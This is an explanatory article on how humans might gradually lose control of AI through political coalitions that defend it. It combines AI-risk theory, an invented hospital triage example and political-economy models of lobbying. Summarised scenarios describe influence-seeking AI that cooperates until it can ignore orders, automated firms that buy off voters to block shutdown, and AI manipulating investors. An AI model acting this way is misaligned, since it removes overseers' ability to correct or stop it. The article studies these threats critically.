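# Gradual loss of control to AI through political coalitions that favor it

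## What losing control through AI's human allies would mean

Loss of control to artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer steer, correct or switch off AI systems on which important things depend. Most accounts of how this might happen describe systems that deceive their operators, copy themselves out of reach or resist shutdown. Control could also be lost more slowly, through ordinary politics. Companies earn money from AI, other companies reorganize around it, towns depend on data centers for income, and some users grow attached to the chatbot they talk to every evening. The people involved can vote, donate, lobby or complain. If enough of them defend AI each time somebody tries to restrict it, a country might become unable to take decisions back from AI systems, even if the systems themselves never resist.

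### Terms

Loss of control has no single accepted definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions and found that even the two with the broadest backing differ. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), concerns "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", a loss that could be temporary. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a research review backed by some thirty governments, counts only cases in which AI systems end up "outside of anyone's control" with no clear way to regain it.

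The higher bar is the useful one here because political decisions are often reversed. A safety law that fails one year and passes three years later isn't a loss of control. The word "anyone" also matters, because a system that still obeys its owner is under somebody's control, even if the rest of the public dislikes the arrangement.

The *International AI Safety Report* separates active loss of control, in which AI systems work against human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand decisions to systems too fast or opaque to check, stop checking because they trust the results, or delegate more than they would like because a competitor already has. Loss of control through political coalitions is mostly passive. It is related to gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. Politics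 adds a reason why people who notice the problem might still fail to fix it.

An AI-favoring coalition is the people and organizations that defend AI deployment in politics because they gain from it or depend on it. They don't have to coordinate. A constituency is a group whose shared interests politicians have reason to consider, such as AI firms or users who depend on AI. The counter-coalition is everyone who organizes against AI deployment or for stricter rules, such as a union or the neighbors of a planned data center.

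### Not a takeover, and not a coup

In the coalition scenario, humans take most of the steps that give AI systems control, and they do so legally and for reasons they would happily give in public. In a takeover, by contrast, AI systems seize power directly, against human resistance.

A coup by a small group of humans using AI is nearly the reverse of losing control through a political coalition. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that an AI workforce loyal to one person would end that need, so a handful of people could seize a state without winning anyone over. A coalition, by contrast, has influence only because it has supporters. Measures against a coup can even strengthen such a coalition. Forethought recommends that developers share advanced capabilities with several independent parties and that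 governments buy military AI from several providers, so that nobody gets exclusive access. That is a sensible precaution against a coup, but every extra provider and customer also has a stake in AI's expansion.

### Who would object to restricting AI

AI developers have the most obvious stake, because they can lose a product or, at worst, the company to a restriction. The stake is nearly as obvious for chipmakers, cloud companies and data-center builders, which plan around the developers' promises to buy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's computing commitments alone at roughly $800 billion. Investors would lose part of the value of their shares, including people who own shares only through a pension fund.

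Firms that have rebuilt their work around AI could lose the ability to do that work without it, which is harder to replace than money. A company that let its translators go or stopped training junior programmers can't return to its old way of working as soon as a regulator asks. Workers on the AI build-out would lose wages, and the towns that host it would lose tax revenue they may already have promised to a school.

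If an AI system were shut down, dependent users would lose a service they rely on for schoolwork, medical questions or company. AI-rights advocates, who hold that some AI systems may have interests that deserve protection, may have no money at stake but could see the shutdown as wronging the system. A few people go further than defending AI rights; the *International AI Safety Report* mentions a founding figure of modern machine learning who holds that humanity "should not resist succession" by AI.

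Governments also rely on AI themselves, and one has already tried to remove a system. In early 2026 Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused. According to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, the president told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately but gave the Pentagon six months because it was already built into military platforms. The Star's *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that some military users stalled and others prepared to return to Claude once the dispute ended, because they thought the alternatives were worse.

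Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Defense Department was on course to meet that deadline, while it rolled out frontier models tuned for military use. So a determined government broke its reliance on one vendor in little more than half a year, over the objections of its own staff. It did not try to do without AI, so we can't tell from this episode whether it could have.

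### What part the AI plays

The scenario comes in three versions, which need very different evidence.

(a) The AI has no aims, and its political role is like that of oil in an oil state. People defend it only because their incomes or routines depend on it, whatever the system's character.

(b) The AI's ordinary behavior wins allies without any intent. For example, a developer trains a chatbot to be helpful and warm because customers stay longer, and some of those customers write angry letters when a legislator proposes to limit the chatbot. A system that argues well for whatever its user asks about could have a similar effect.

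(c) The AI cultivates allies on purpose. It has some goal of its own, and human supporters help it pursue that goal by making restriction or shutdown less likely.

Almost all the available evidence bears on (a) and (b). The nearest thing to evidence for (c) comes from laboratory tests for deception and related traits. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 such studies on eight properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and persuasion. It rated loss of control from power-seeking AI "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious flaws, above all that results from artificial test settings may not carry over to real use. This rating grades the evidence and is not a probability. The systems tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the grade may well understate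 what newer ones can do. The eight properties do not include cultivating political support, and the paper excludes passive loss of control.

The versions can also combine, since a coalition formed only for money would protect a scheming AI system just as well as a harmless one.

### The four links

For the scenario to end in loss of control, four things must all hold.

1. Growth: deployment enlarges the constituency that defends AI.
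2. Victory: that constituency wins contested decisions against what most people want.
3. Entrenchment: each win makes the next reversal harder.
4. Transfer: effective decisions pass to AI systems, and not merely to the humans who own or run them.

The argument has four steps that must all hold, so it is less likely to be right than any single step. Someone who gives each step a 70 percent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument 24 percent. That number is only an illustration, but it shows why good evidence for one step, such as a record year of AI lobbying, supports the whole argument much less than it may seem to.

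If their political support doesn't grow, AI companies will be an ordinary industry lobby, about as strong in ten years as they are now. It is quite possible that deploying AI will create opponents faster than supporters. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects deeper dependence on AI to make restraint politically harder, but adds that job losses and criminal misuse could reduce public support.

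If the coalition grows but doesn't win, legislatures restrict AI anyway. The clause about what most people want excludes deployments that a majority favors, since approving those is ordinary democracy. A majority could also hand over control and later regret it, but explaining that wouldn't require a coalition.

The change lasts only if it becomes entrenched. Otherwise the coalition may win this year, lose after the next scandal, and see its policies reversed. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, sorted 15 threats to that option by how hard each would be to undo. He rated AI companies' influence "reversible" and society's dependence on AI "difficult", and judged that each makes the effects of the other worse. These ratings are one analyst's judgment and aren't based on measurement, but the split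 is plausible, since an election can remove a lobby's allies from office but can't restore a profession that AI has replaced.

Entrenchment can also happen without a vote. *Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Google redesigning the part of its Chrome browser that runs extensions. Volunteers had long maintained shared filter lists for blocking unwanted content. The lists survived the redesign, but Chrome could no longer run them in full. Anyone who wanted the old arrangement back would have had to rebuild the software it ran on, so the engineering decision made a later political decision to reverse it harder to carry out.

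Transfer is the easiest link to forget and probably the weakest. Even if the first three hold completely, so that AI companies grow, win and can't be dislodged, their executives and owners may still tell the systems what to do. The result would then be oligarchy, meaning rule by a few, or regulatory capture, where an industry bends its regulator to its own interest. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes such an outcome, in which a small number of humans make all the important decisions. It might be terrible, but those few could still turn the AI systems off, and the remedies would be aimed at powerful people.

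*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the wider theory, raises a fair objection that anyone defending the coalition scenario needs to answer. Even if human labor loses its value, humans will by default still own the capital, and a few dozen people will run the leading companies and states. It is unclear why they would compete so fiercely, or drift so far, that they too lose power, when truthful AI advisers could warn them. The notes conclude that the convincing versions of the theory either require misaligned AI, meaning systems whose aims depart from what people intended, or end with power in a few human hands. They guess that the disempowerment of all humans by well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either of those.

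### An invented example: the triage system

In a hypothetical case, a network of thirty hospitals buys an AI system to sort emergency patients by urgency. Waits fall from four hours to ninety minutes. The network stops replacing triage nurses when they retire, and patients start checking their symptoms on the vendor's app before leaving home. After two years, researchers find that the system ranks women with unusual heart-attack symptoms too low, and that some of them died waiting. The state health department proposes suspending the system for six months, and most residents support the proposal.

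The hospitals object to suspending the triage app because they no longer have the nurses to replace it. They also say, perhaps rightly, that longer waits would kill people too. Patients with chronic illnesses object because the app is the first thing in years to get them seen on time. The vendor has a corrected version nearly ready and fears that one suspension will lead to ten. Its investors fear for the share price. None of these people is lying, and nobody has coordinated them. Most had no opinion about triage software two years earlier, so the coalition that favors it has grown.

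The department backs down and accepts the corrected version with quarterly reports. This is a victory, but so far it is also normal politics, since regulators make similar bargains over drugs and aircraft, sometimes wisely.

A second fault turns up three years later. By now insurers pay according to the system's urgency scores, the local nursing school has dropped its triage course, and the newest hospital has a waiting room half the usual size. Suspending the system would first require two years of hiring. This entrenchment is discouraging, but it is still a political problem. A governor willing to accept the consequences could end the arrangement, and the vendor could end it with one instruction to its engineers.

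A decade later in this scenario, the system sets staffing and budgets as well as the order of the queue. A second AI system audits it, and a third drafts the health department's assessment of the audit. Executives and officials sign what they receive, since no one on either side has sorted patients by hand for years. Then a pattern of deaths appears, and this time the governor, the hospital board and the vendor all want the system off. But they can't run the hospitals without it, or tell whether a replacement would be better without relying on the systems they doubt. The vendor's engineers no longer understand it well enough to change how it ranks people. This is no longer normal politics, because one side has won the argument completely and still no one can regain control of the decision.

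Humans have lost control of the system only if none of them could still redirect it. If the vendor's executives could quietly move their friends to the front of the queue, control has not passed to the AI, and the state's problem is a company with too much power. Losing control of one hospital network would be a local disaster, and hospitals elsewhere could take in its patients and lend it nurses. Society as a whole would lose control only if the same thing happened in so many hospitals, banks, ministries and armies that nobody outside was left to help.

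## Theory from AI risk research: losing influence without a takeover

AI risk researchers have proposed that institutions treat people tolerably well largely because they need people, and that AI could end that need almost everywhere. This single change could spread the hospital network's trouble to a whole society.

### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the fullest version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They examine what keeps the economy, the state and culture roughly in line with what people want. People exert some control explicitly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They think people's implicit influence may matter more, which comes from all three systems depending on human labor and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

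Their example for the economy is a cup of coffee. People in rich countries can reliably buy one because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because customers earn money from their own work. Nobody has to plan this or care about the customer. Consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of the US economy, and the share that pays for labor has stayed near 60 percent for over a century.

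States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so governments have reason to educate them and avoid enraging them. Culture protects people less, but ideologies that ruined the communities that believed in them usually disappeared with those communities.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for that work too. Firms that keep humans in charge would lose business to firms that don't, and states would face similar pressure from rival states. People would stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which would make it harder to do without AI later.

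People lose influence as they become less needed. Workers have little leverage in a strike if their employer can run the plant without them, and a boycott has little effect if the boycotters have no money. Where markets or governments already reward something harmful, AI systems might pursue the reward more effectively than people did. Those with influence in one system can also use it to change others, as when a company spends its profits on changing a law. If people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture together, they could end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and in the worst case unable to feed themselves, even if no AI system seeks power.

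Retired people are hard for this theory to explain. They do little paid work and few could fight in a war, yet most democracies treat them fairly well because they vote. A defender could reply that these states still depend on everyone else, so nobody knows how much influence a vote would give people once a state needs no one's labor. That's true, but it means the theory's most important premise is about a situation that has never occurred.

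### Who defends the change

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice that they were losing influence and stop it. Part of their answer is that many people have reasons not to, and they give examples that already exist. AI companies oppose some regulation to protect future profits. States compete in AI research for economic and strategic advantage. Some people who have romantic or otherwise intense relationships with AI systems are trying to reduce the stigma, for their own sake. These groups don't need to know about each other or want AI to hold power.

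Money connects them, because companies that replace workers with AI grow richer and can spend more on shaping policy and public opinion. More favorable laws and attitudes then let these companies replace more workers. Some of this requires no lobbying, because politicians who want their districts to prosper may favor economically powerful groups anyway. Political scientists have modeled this pattern in detail. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies that invest heavily in frontier AI own most of the largest social media sites.

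This is an argument that such coalitions would grow. It gives weaker support for the claim that they would win, because its examples show groups trying to get their way, not succeeding against a majority. The paper's historical parallel is the tobacco industry, which influenced policy and attitudes for decades but eventually lost many of those fights. The loop also leaves little room for a counter-coalition. Displaced workers appear in it mainly as people who have lost their leverage, but before that they would be angry voters, possibly for many years.

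### The oil-state comparison

The closest precedent is the rentier state, which relies mainly on outside income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. As Kulveit and colleagues summarize the research, people who pay no tax participate less in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep elites and the military loyal. Most governments still rely heavily on taxing their citizens. If taxes on AI profits replaced those taxes, a government would lose less by ignoring voters or cutting back their rights, and it wouldn't need good schools to maintain its revenue.

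Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and paying everybody an income, only shifts the burden. Citizens who used to fund the state would depend on it, so the state would gain economic leverage over them just as they lost theirs over it. Other remedies have the same flaw. A government strong enough to protect people from manipulative AI content would also have considerable power over what they read. Giving voters more direct power over the state would leave it more exposed to whatever is shaping the voters' opinions.

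Although an AI dividend is meant to protect people from AI's effects, it would also enlarge the constituency that defends AI, because every recipient would lose money when the government restricted AI companies. The paper doesn't make this point explicitly, but it follows from the argument.

The comparison with rentier states gives the claim only limited support. Kulveit and colleagues use it as an illustration and don't test the claim, and much may depend on what a country was like before the money arrived. Norway was a democracy when it found oil, and it still is one. More importantly, where citizens of oil states lost influence, they lost it to a royal family, a ruling party or an army, and never to the oil itself. So the comparison bears on victory and entrenchment, because it suggests how a government could ignore most people for a long time and stay in power, but it doesn't support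 transfer.

### Bad measures and runaway competition

Two earlier accounts come closer to explaining how humans could lose control of decisions altogether. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. For example, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whatever works. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded.

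Machine learning improves a system by trial and error against a measured score, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap. Police forces would get better at reducing complaints, eventually in part by suppressing them. Companies would get better at making profits, eventually mostly by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators and worse. People would spot and patch such failures for a while, but later the arrangement would become too complex for human reasoning, and the patches would come from automated trial and error. Countries that slowed this process would fall behind.

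Christiano doubts that there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Many people really would be getting richer, and in the short run the process would look much like corporate lobbying. This makes the theory hard to check against lobbying records, because the early stages of his scenario would leave much the same records as the everyday influence of a rich industry.

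The other half of Christiano's account concerns AI systems that seek influence. Such a system would score well in training, since scoring well is a good way to get influence. At first it would make itself useful, earning money for its owners and giving policy advice that seems reasonable. Once people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automated systems, it would have less reason to cooperate. Generals might then issue an order and find that nothing happens. If the failure turned into open conflict, Christiano expects that many humans would sympathize with the AI systems. He thinks it very plausible that training would produce influence-seeking by default, but says he doesn't know how often. In this theory, AI systems win allies deliberately, and the theory depends on the wider case for misaligned AI.

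*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) describes failure without a single culprit. It focuses on processes that reach the same result whoever carries out each step. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front.

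In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that manages their staff better than human managers do, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated firms increasingly trade with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from firms outside it. People get very cheap goods, but board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve humanity or just keep it content. Eventually the machines use up things that only living creatures need, such as farmland and drinking water.

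Critch then retells the story with different details to show that the ending doesn't depend on them. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the automated companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries relax their rules too or lose significance. When some citizens ask for a shutdown, governments realize they would have to fight a civil war against the companies "and the people depending on them to survive", so no shutdown occurs. In the fastest version, automated organizations build free housing, give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation, and run news sites that cover the new economy favorably.

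These versions contain almost all of the coalition scenario. More people come to depend on the machines and block a shutdown, reversing course would eventually mean civil war, and control passes to the machines. But Critch wrote all of these versions, and they all assume that competition keeps rewarding less human control however bad the results become. Varying who does what shows that the ending doesn't depend on those details, but it can't show that the assumption is true.

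### Dependence too costly to undo

More recent work focuses on why people couldn't reverse course. A short passage on the erosion of control in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a cycle in which AI speeds up business until people need more AI just to keep pace. Systems that began by writing emails end up running supply chains. People lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching the systems off would cut off their livelihoods. Armies are in the same position, because a modern force without AI would lose to one that had it.

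Hendrycks and colleagues compare such AI to the power grid, which no country can shut off without immense harm. The comparison is good, though perhaps not in the way they intend, because everyone depends on the grid but engineers still decide where the electricity goes. Dependence can make a technology impossible to remove, which is entrenchment, while leaving people able to redirect it. Transfer would also require the operators to forget how the technology works or lose the ability to change it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that people lose skills, but the passage gives no evidence of how quickly or completely.

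Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, offers a political reason for that loss. Policy myopia is the habit of attending to visible crises while neglecting slow structural problems. Sahoo imagines governments after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. AI systems that select news to hold attention make every crisis more salient. Each crisis pulls money and analysts away from long-range work, and the experts who did that work leave. The government then has fewer people who can question its AI systems' recommendations, so it delegates more. The values that designers built into the systems also stay fixed while the public's values change. Elections continue, but representatives approve recommendations they cannot judge.

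This chain involves no lobby, so if Sahoo is right, even a weak coalition could benefit from entrenchment it did nothing to cause. Sahoo proposes deliberately inefficient remedies, including prevention budgets that can't be diverted to crises and a requirement that humans deliberate over the most important decisions. But the claim that policy myopia is the "primary mechanism" of disempowerment seems too strong. Central banks and statistical offices have kept doing slow, dull work through repeated political crises, and the paper doesn't explain why such offices couldn't survive under AGI too.

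### Do people lose power to AI, or to other people?

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) calls humanity disenfranchised to the extent that humans lack influence over how civilization develops, so rule by a single human dictator wouldn't count. He is writing about AI systems that seize power, and he concludes that even then the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, which is so far speculative. A gradual loss of control would have to lead to the same outcome without AI seizing power.

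Critics doubt that humans would lose control to AI systems that do what their owners ask. The profits would go to the owners, who could spend them on art, yachts or political campaigns, so some humans would become very rich and powerful. On this view, it isn't clear why the companies in Critch's production web, whose systems work for the shareholders, would end up producing things that no shareholder wants.

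Kulveit and colleagues answer that a great deal of power could pass to AI systems anyway, because AI labor would be too fast, too large-scale and too complex for people to oversee. A defender of Critch can add that boards would willingly give up some control. A board that reviews every major decision is slower than a rival that doesn't, so it tells its AI chief executive to stop bringing it those decisions. All the boards might wish the others would slow down, but any board that did so alone would fall behind.

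This explains why owners would supervise less, but it doesn't quite explain why they couldn't resume, or why the AI chief executive would refuse to change course when they asked. A system that keeps its owners content while drifting from what they want is misaligned in the ordinary sense. The critics therefore have the stronger argument on transfer, unless the gradual account includes misaligned AI. The notes in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* reach the same conclusion.

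The law might make it harder to tell whether humans are in control. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation", a firm owned by humans and run by AI systems that could hold property and make contracts in its own name. To ensure accountability, every act of the firm would carry a digital certificate traceable to an identifiable human owner. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could delegate to other AI systems. Humans would formally control the firm, but their actual control would depend on whether the owner understood the business well enough to object and could get the certificate back.

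Some people expect to live off their shares if wages disappear, and simple arithmetic gives this view some support. Suppose one group of owners reinvests 99 percent of its income, while another reinvests 95 percent and spends the rest on human needs. Suppose also that each group's wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share it reinvests. By the time the first group's wealth has grown 10,000-fold, the second group's has grown about 6,900-fold. The second group has slowly lost ground but is still extremely rich, so competition alone wouldn't ruin it any time soon.

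The usual reply is historical, such as Beren Millidge's argument, cited by Kulveit and colleagues, that owning capital doesn't preserve power when growth is rapid. The example is the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners have reason to take this seriously, but the entrepreneurs were human, so the example shows power moving between people rather than to AI. *What failure looks like* describes a worry that is closer to a transfer of power to AI. Investors own their shares on paper, while AI advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money is having an effect, which again requires deceptive AI.

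A simpler weakness of capital is that property rights depend on the state to enforce them, so owners who rely on their shares are relying on the government to still have reasons to protect them. Capital also does nothing for people who don't own any. Spreading share ownership more widely would help them, but it would also give more voters a stake in AI's expansion.

A third group of critics hopes that AI advisers will help people keep control. If honest and capable systems are widely available, citizens and officials can ask them whether they are losing control and what to do about it. A union could have as good an AI lobbyist as the company it bargains with. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with events. The few governments with the most power over AI might also learn of a coming disaster early enough to agree on limits,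 much as the nuclear powers have so far avoided destroying one another. This objection concerns victory and entrenchment, since a well-advised public should win more often and notice sooner what it is about to lose.

But good advice doesn't settle conflicts of interest. Governments have had sound scientific advice on climate change for decades and have acted far more slowly than it called for. In the invented triage case, an honest adviser would have told the hospital board that suspending the system would lengthen waits, and it would have been right. An adviser loyal to a company would presumably help it lobby. The nuclear comparison seems apt if leaders can see that they are about to die. Losing control through a coalition looks more like climate change, because life may stay comfortable for most people while their influence shrinks, and there are respectable reasons for each delay.

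### Rates, thresholds and probabilities

Theory of this kind can show how one step might lead to the next, but not how fast the steps follow, when they become irreversible, or how likely the whole sequence is.

In Sahoo's numerical simulation, human capacity to govern falls to the point of no return within 15 to 20 years if nobody intervenes, and within 25 to 35 years if governments adopt standard safeguards, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions. These figures reflect the model's assumptions, since the point of no return is a feature of the model and the main text contains no measurement of any real government's capacity. At most, the simulation shows that, within the model, those safeguards delay the outcome without preventing it.

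Kulveit and colleagues are more cautious and list the thresholds as an open research question. In the meantime, they suggest measuring things like the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation. These measures could show a trend, but if AI made 30 percent of major corporate decisions, nobody could say from the theory whether that was harmless or too much.

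The available probability estimates are personal judgments. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate by Critch of an additional 50 percent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. The one-in-ten comparison in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is also a guess. Neither figure follows from the mechanisms, because both depend on what owners, officials and voters would do as their influence declined.

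## Theory from political economy: interest groups and regulatory capture

Since the 1960s, economists have asked how a small industry in a democracy can win policies that most voters would reject. Their answers concern the second link, victory, which AI risk researchers mostly assume. The economists also have good explanations for why industries often lose or win less than they asked for.

### Why small groups organize and large ones don't

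Suppose, using invented numbers, that a proposed safety rule would cost five AI companies $2 billion a year each and would be worth about $77 a year to each of a country's 260 million adults. The total cost would be $10 billion a year and the total benefit $20 billion. The adults would easily win a referendum on the rule, but Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives a reason to expect the companies to win if no referendum is held.

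Everyone in a group benefits from a victory whether or not they helped to win it. An adult who spends a Saturday campaigning for the rule hardly changes its chances, so it makes sense to stay home and hope that other people go. If most people reason this way, hardly anyone goes, even though they would all be better off if everyone did. By contrast, a company could profit from spending $50 million on lobbyists even if the other four spent nothing, as long as this made the rule at least 2.5 percentage points less likely to pass. With only five companies, each can also see who isn't paying.

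Large groups do sometimes organize, but Olson thought this happens mainly when an organization also offers its members something they want apart from the cause. The American Medical Association, for example, gave doctors a journal and help with malpractice suits, and could then use their dues to lobby. Olson called such lobbying a by-product.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies this reasoning to technology law. He expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them, because each voter has too little at stake to compete. He concludes that legislatures should mostly leave AI to existing general law, which many AI companies would also like.

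Taken strictly, Olson's logic implies that almost nobody would vote or join an environmental group, yet millions of people do both. A group's large size is better seen as a handicap that enough anger or conviction can overcome. Most of AI's supporters also face this handicap, since they would only slightly miss a chatbot and so have no more reason to campaign than people who would be slightly safer without it.

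### Industries that want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Most people had assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. The state can force people to comply, which no company can do, and an industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices.

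Stigler expected industries to prefer rules that keep out new competitors over cash subsidies, because subsidies would attract new competitors who would take a share. His examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start since its creation in 1938. In trucking, the number of federally licensed carriers kept falling even though truckers applied for more than 5,000 new licenses a year.

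Stigler's main test concerns the competition between railroads and trucks. Trucks began taking freight from the railroads in the 1920s, and by the early 1930s every state limited how much a truck could weigh. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Stigler found that states had stricter limits where railroad hauls were short, because trucks threatened the railroads most there, and looser limits where many farmers owned trucks. States with better roads also had looser limits, as we would expect if they were protecting their highways.

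Regulation followed the interests of more than one organized group. The railroads didn't get everything they wanted, because farmers had come to rely on trucks. The railroads were also an old industry using the state against a new technology, which is nearly the opposite of the AI scenario.

Stigler's article became the standard reference for regulatory capture, although he never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Some readers concluded that regulation always does more harm than the problem it addresses. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that political distortion is widespread but rejects that conclusion, which holds only in some cases.

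### Why industries rarely get everything

Sam Peltzman, in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), asked how a politician who wants votes would set an industry's price. Higher prices please producers and annoy consumers. At the price that maximizes the industry's profit, a small cut costs the industry almost nothing, because profits are flat at their peak, but it saves consumers money on every unit they buy. The politician therefore gains more support than he loses by cutting the price a little, so the industry never gets its ideal price. Consumers usually don't get theirs either, because producers will reward the politician for allowing them some profit.

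This suggests that AI companies would usually face some rules. The first few safeguards may cost them little, and politicians can show those safeguards to worried voters. A law that makes companies publish a safety plan could pass easily while a law that lets a regulator stop a product fails. The number of laws passed could therefore overstate the counter-coalition's success.

Gary Becker's *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983) explains why groups that lose from a policy fight back. Transferring money from one group to another wastes some of the money, and the waste grows faster than the transfer. For example, the first billion dollars an industry gains might cost everyone else $1.1 billion, and the tenth might cost them $3 billion. Each further gain gives opponents more reason to resist, until the two sides' efforts balance. Policies that do a lot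 of damage for each dollar of benefit should therefore be hard to keep.

Becker's argument is probably the best theoretical reason to doubt that an AI-favoring coalition would keep winning. If AI caused growing harm, the people harmed would have growing reason to organize. That isn't enough, though, because Becker's groups compete by spending money and effort, and the outcome depends on how well each group turns these into influence. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI would take away workers' income and their leverage together. In that case workers would be less able to resist even as their reasons to do so grew, and the balance between the groups might not return.

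### What it costs to buy off a rule

Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, which became a journal article in 1994, put a price on influence. In their model, industries offer politicians contributions in return for protection from foreign competition. The politicians want contributions, but they also care about the general welfare, perhaps because unhappy voters might remove them. Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga (2009), in *What Governments Maximize and Why*, write what the government tries to maximize as

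G = aW + C

where C is total contributions and W is social welfare, measured in dollars and including the industries' own profits. The number a is the weight on welfare. If a is 10, politicians want ten dollars in contributions for every dollar of harm they do to the country.

The safety rule is worth $20 billion a year to the adults and costs the five companies $10 billion, so it raises W by $10 billion. Dropping it would therefore lower the politicians' payoff by a times $10 billion, and the companies would have to make up for that loss. The companies will pay at most $10 billion, since the rule would cost them that much.

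The companies would save $10 billion if politicians dropped the rule. If a is 0.5, politicians will drop it for anything over $5 billion, so both sides can profit from a deal. If a is 3, they want $30 billion, which is more than the companies would save. The companies can pay enough to get the rule dropped only if a is below 1.

More generally, if a rule costs an industry c and is worth b to everyone else, the industry can afford to stop it only when

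a < c / (b − c)

The right-hand side is very large when b is only slightly above c. If the rule were worth $10.5 billion to the adults instead of $20 billion, the companies could stop it at any a below 20. So in this model, industries mostly defeat rules that are barely worth having, unless politicians care very little about welfare.

The example also assumes that the adults offer nothing, because Olson's problem keeps them from acting together. If they could, they would pay up to $20 billion to keep the rule, and the companies would lose regardless of the value of a.

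W is measured in dollars and doesn't show how many voters support a policy. This matters for the victory link because a majority might want a rule that lowers W or oppose one that raises it. A low value of a would mean that companies can buy policies that make the country poorer, which often, but not always, means defeating the majority.

### Estimates of a

Economists have estimated *a* from trade policy, where the model's variables are easiest to measure. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, examined how much non-tariff barriers protected about 100 US manufacturing industries in 1983. The pattern broadly fitted the model, but they estimated that the government put a weight of about 0.98 on welfare and 0.02 on contributions, which means that *a* was roughly 50 to 70. The data narrowly ruled out a government that cared only about welfare.

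With a = 50, the five companies could stop the safety rule only if it was worth less than $10.2 billion to the adults, which would make it almost useless.

Gawande and colleagues used tariffs from 1988 to 2000 to estimate *a*, the weight a government puts on public welfare relative to political contributions, for 54 countries. It was 0.06 in Nepal and 0.16 in Bangladesh, and richer countries generally had much higher values. The US estimate was over 26, but it fell below 7 after the researchers allowed for governments that use tariffs to protect workers' incomes. A reasonable change in method can therefore change the estimate for one country about fourfold.

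Even a value of 7 would be reassuring if it applied to AI, but there are reasons to doubt that it does. The method infers how much politicians care about welfare partly from how low trade barriers are. Barriers might be low for other reasons, such as exporters' fear of retaliation, in which case the estimate of *a* would be too high. Goldberg and Maggi's estimates also imply that lobbies represented more than 80 percent of the population, which is hard to reconcile with Olson's theory, though that figure was very uncertain.

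The damage from a tariff is fairly easy to calculate, but nobody can calculate the value of an AI rule that makes a rare disaster a little less likely. Politicians who care a great deal about welfare can still drop a good rule if a company persuades them that it's a bad one, and in the model this would look like a principled decision.

### Why is there so little money in politics?

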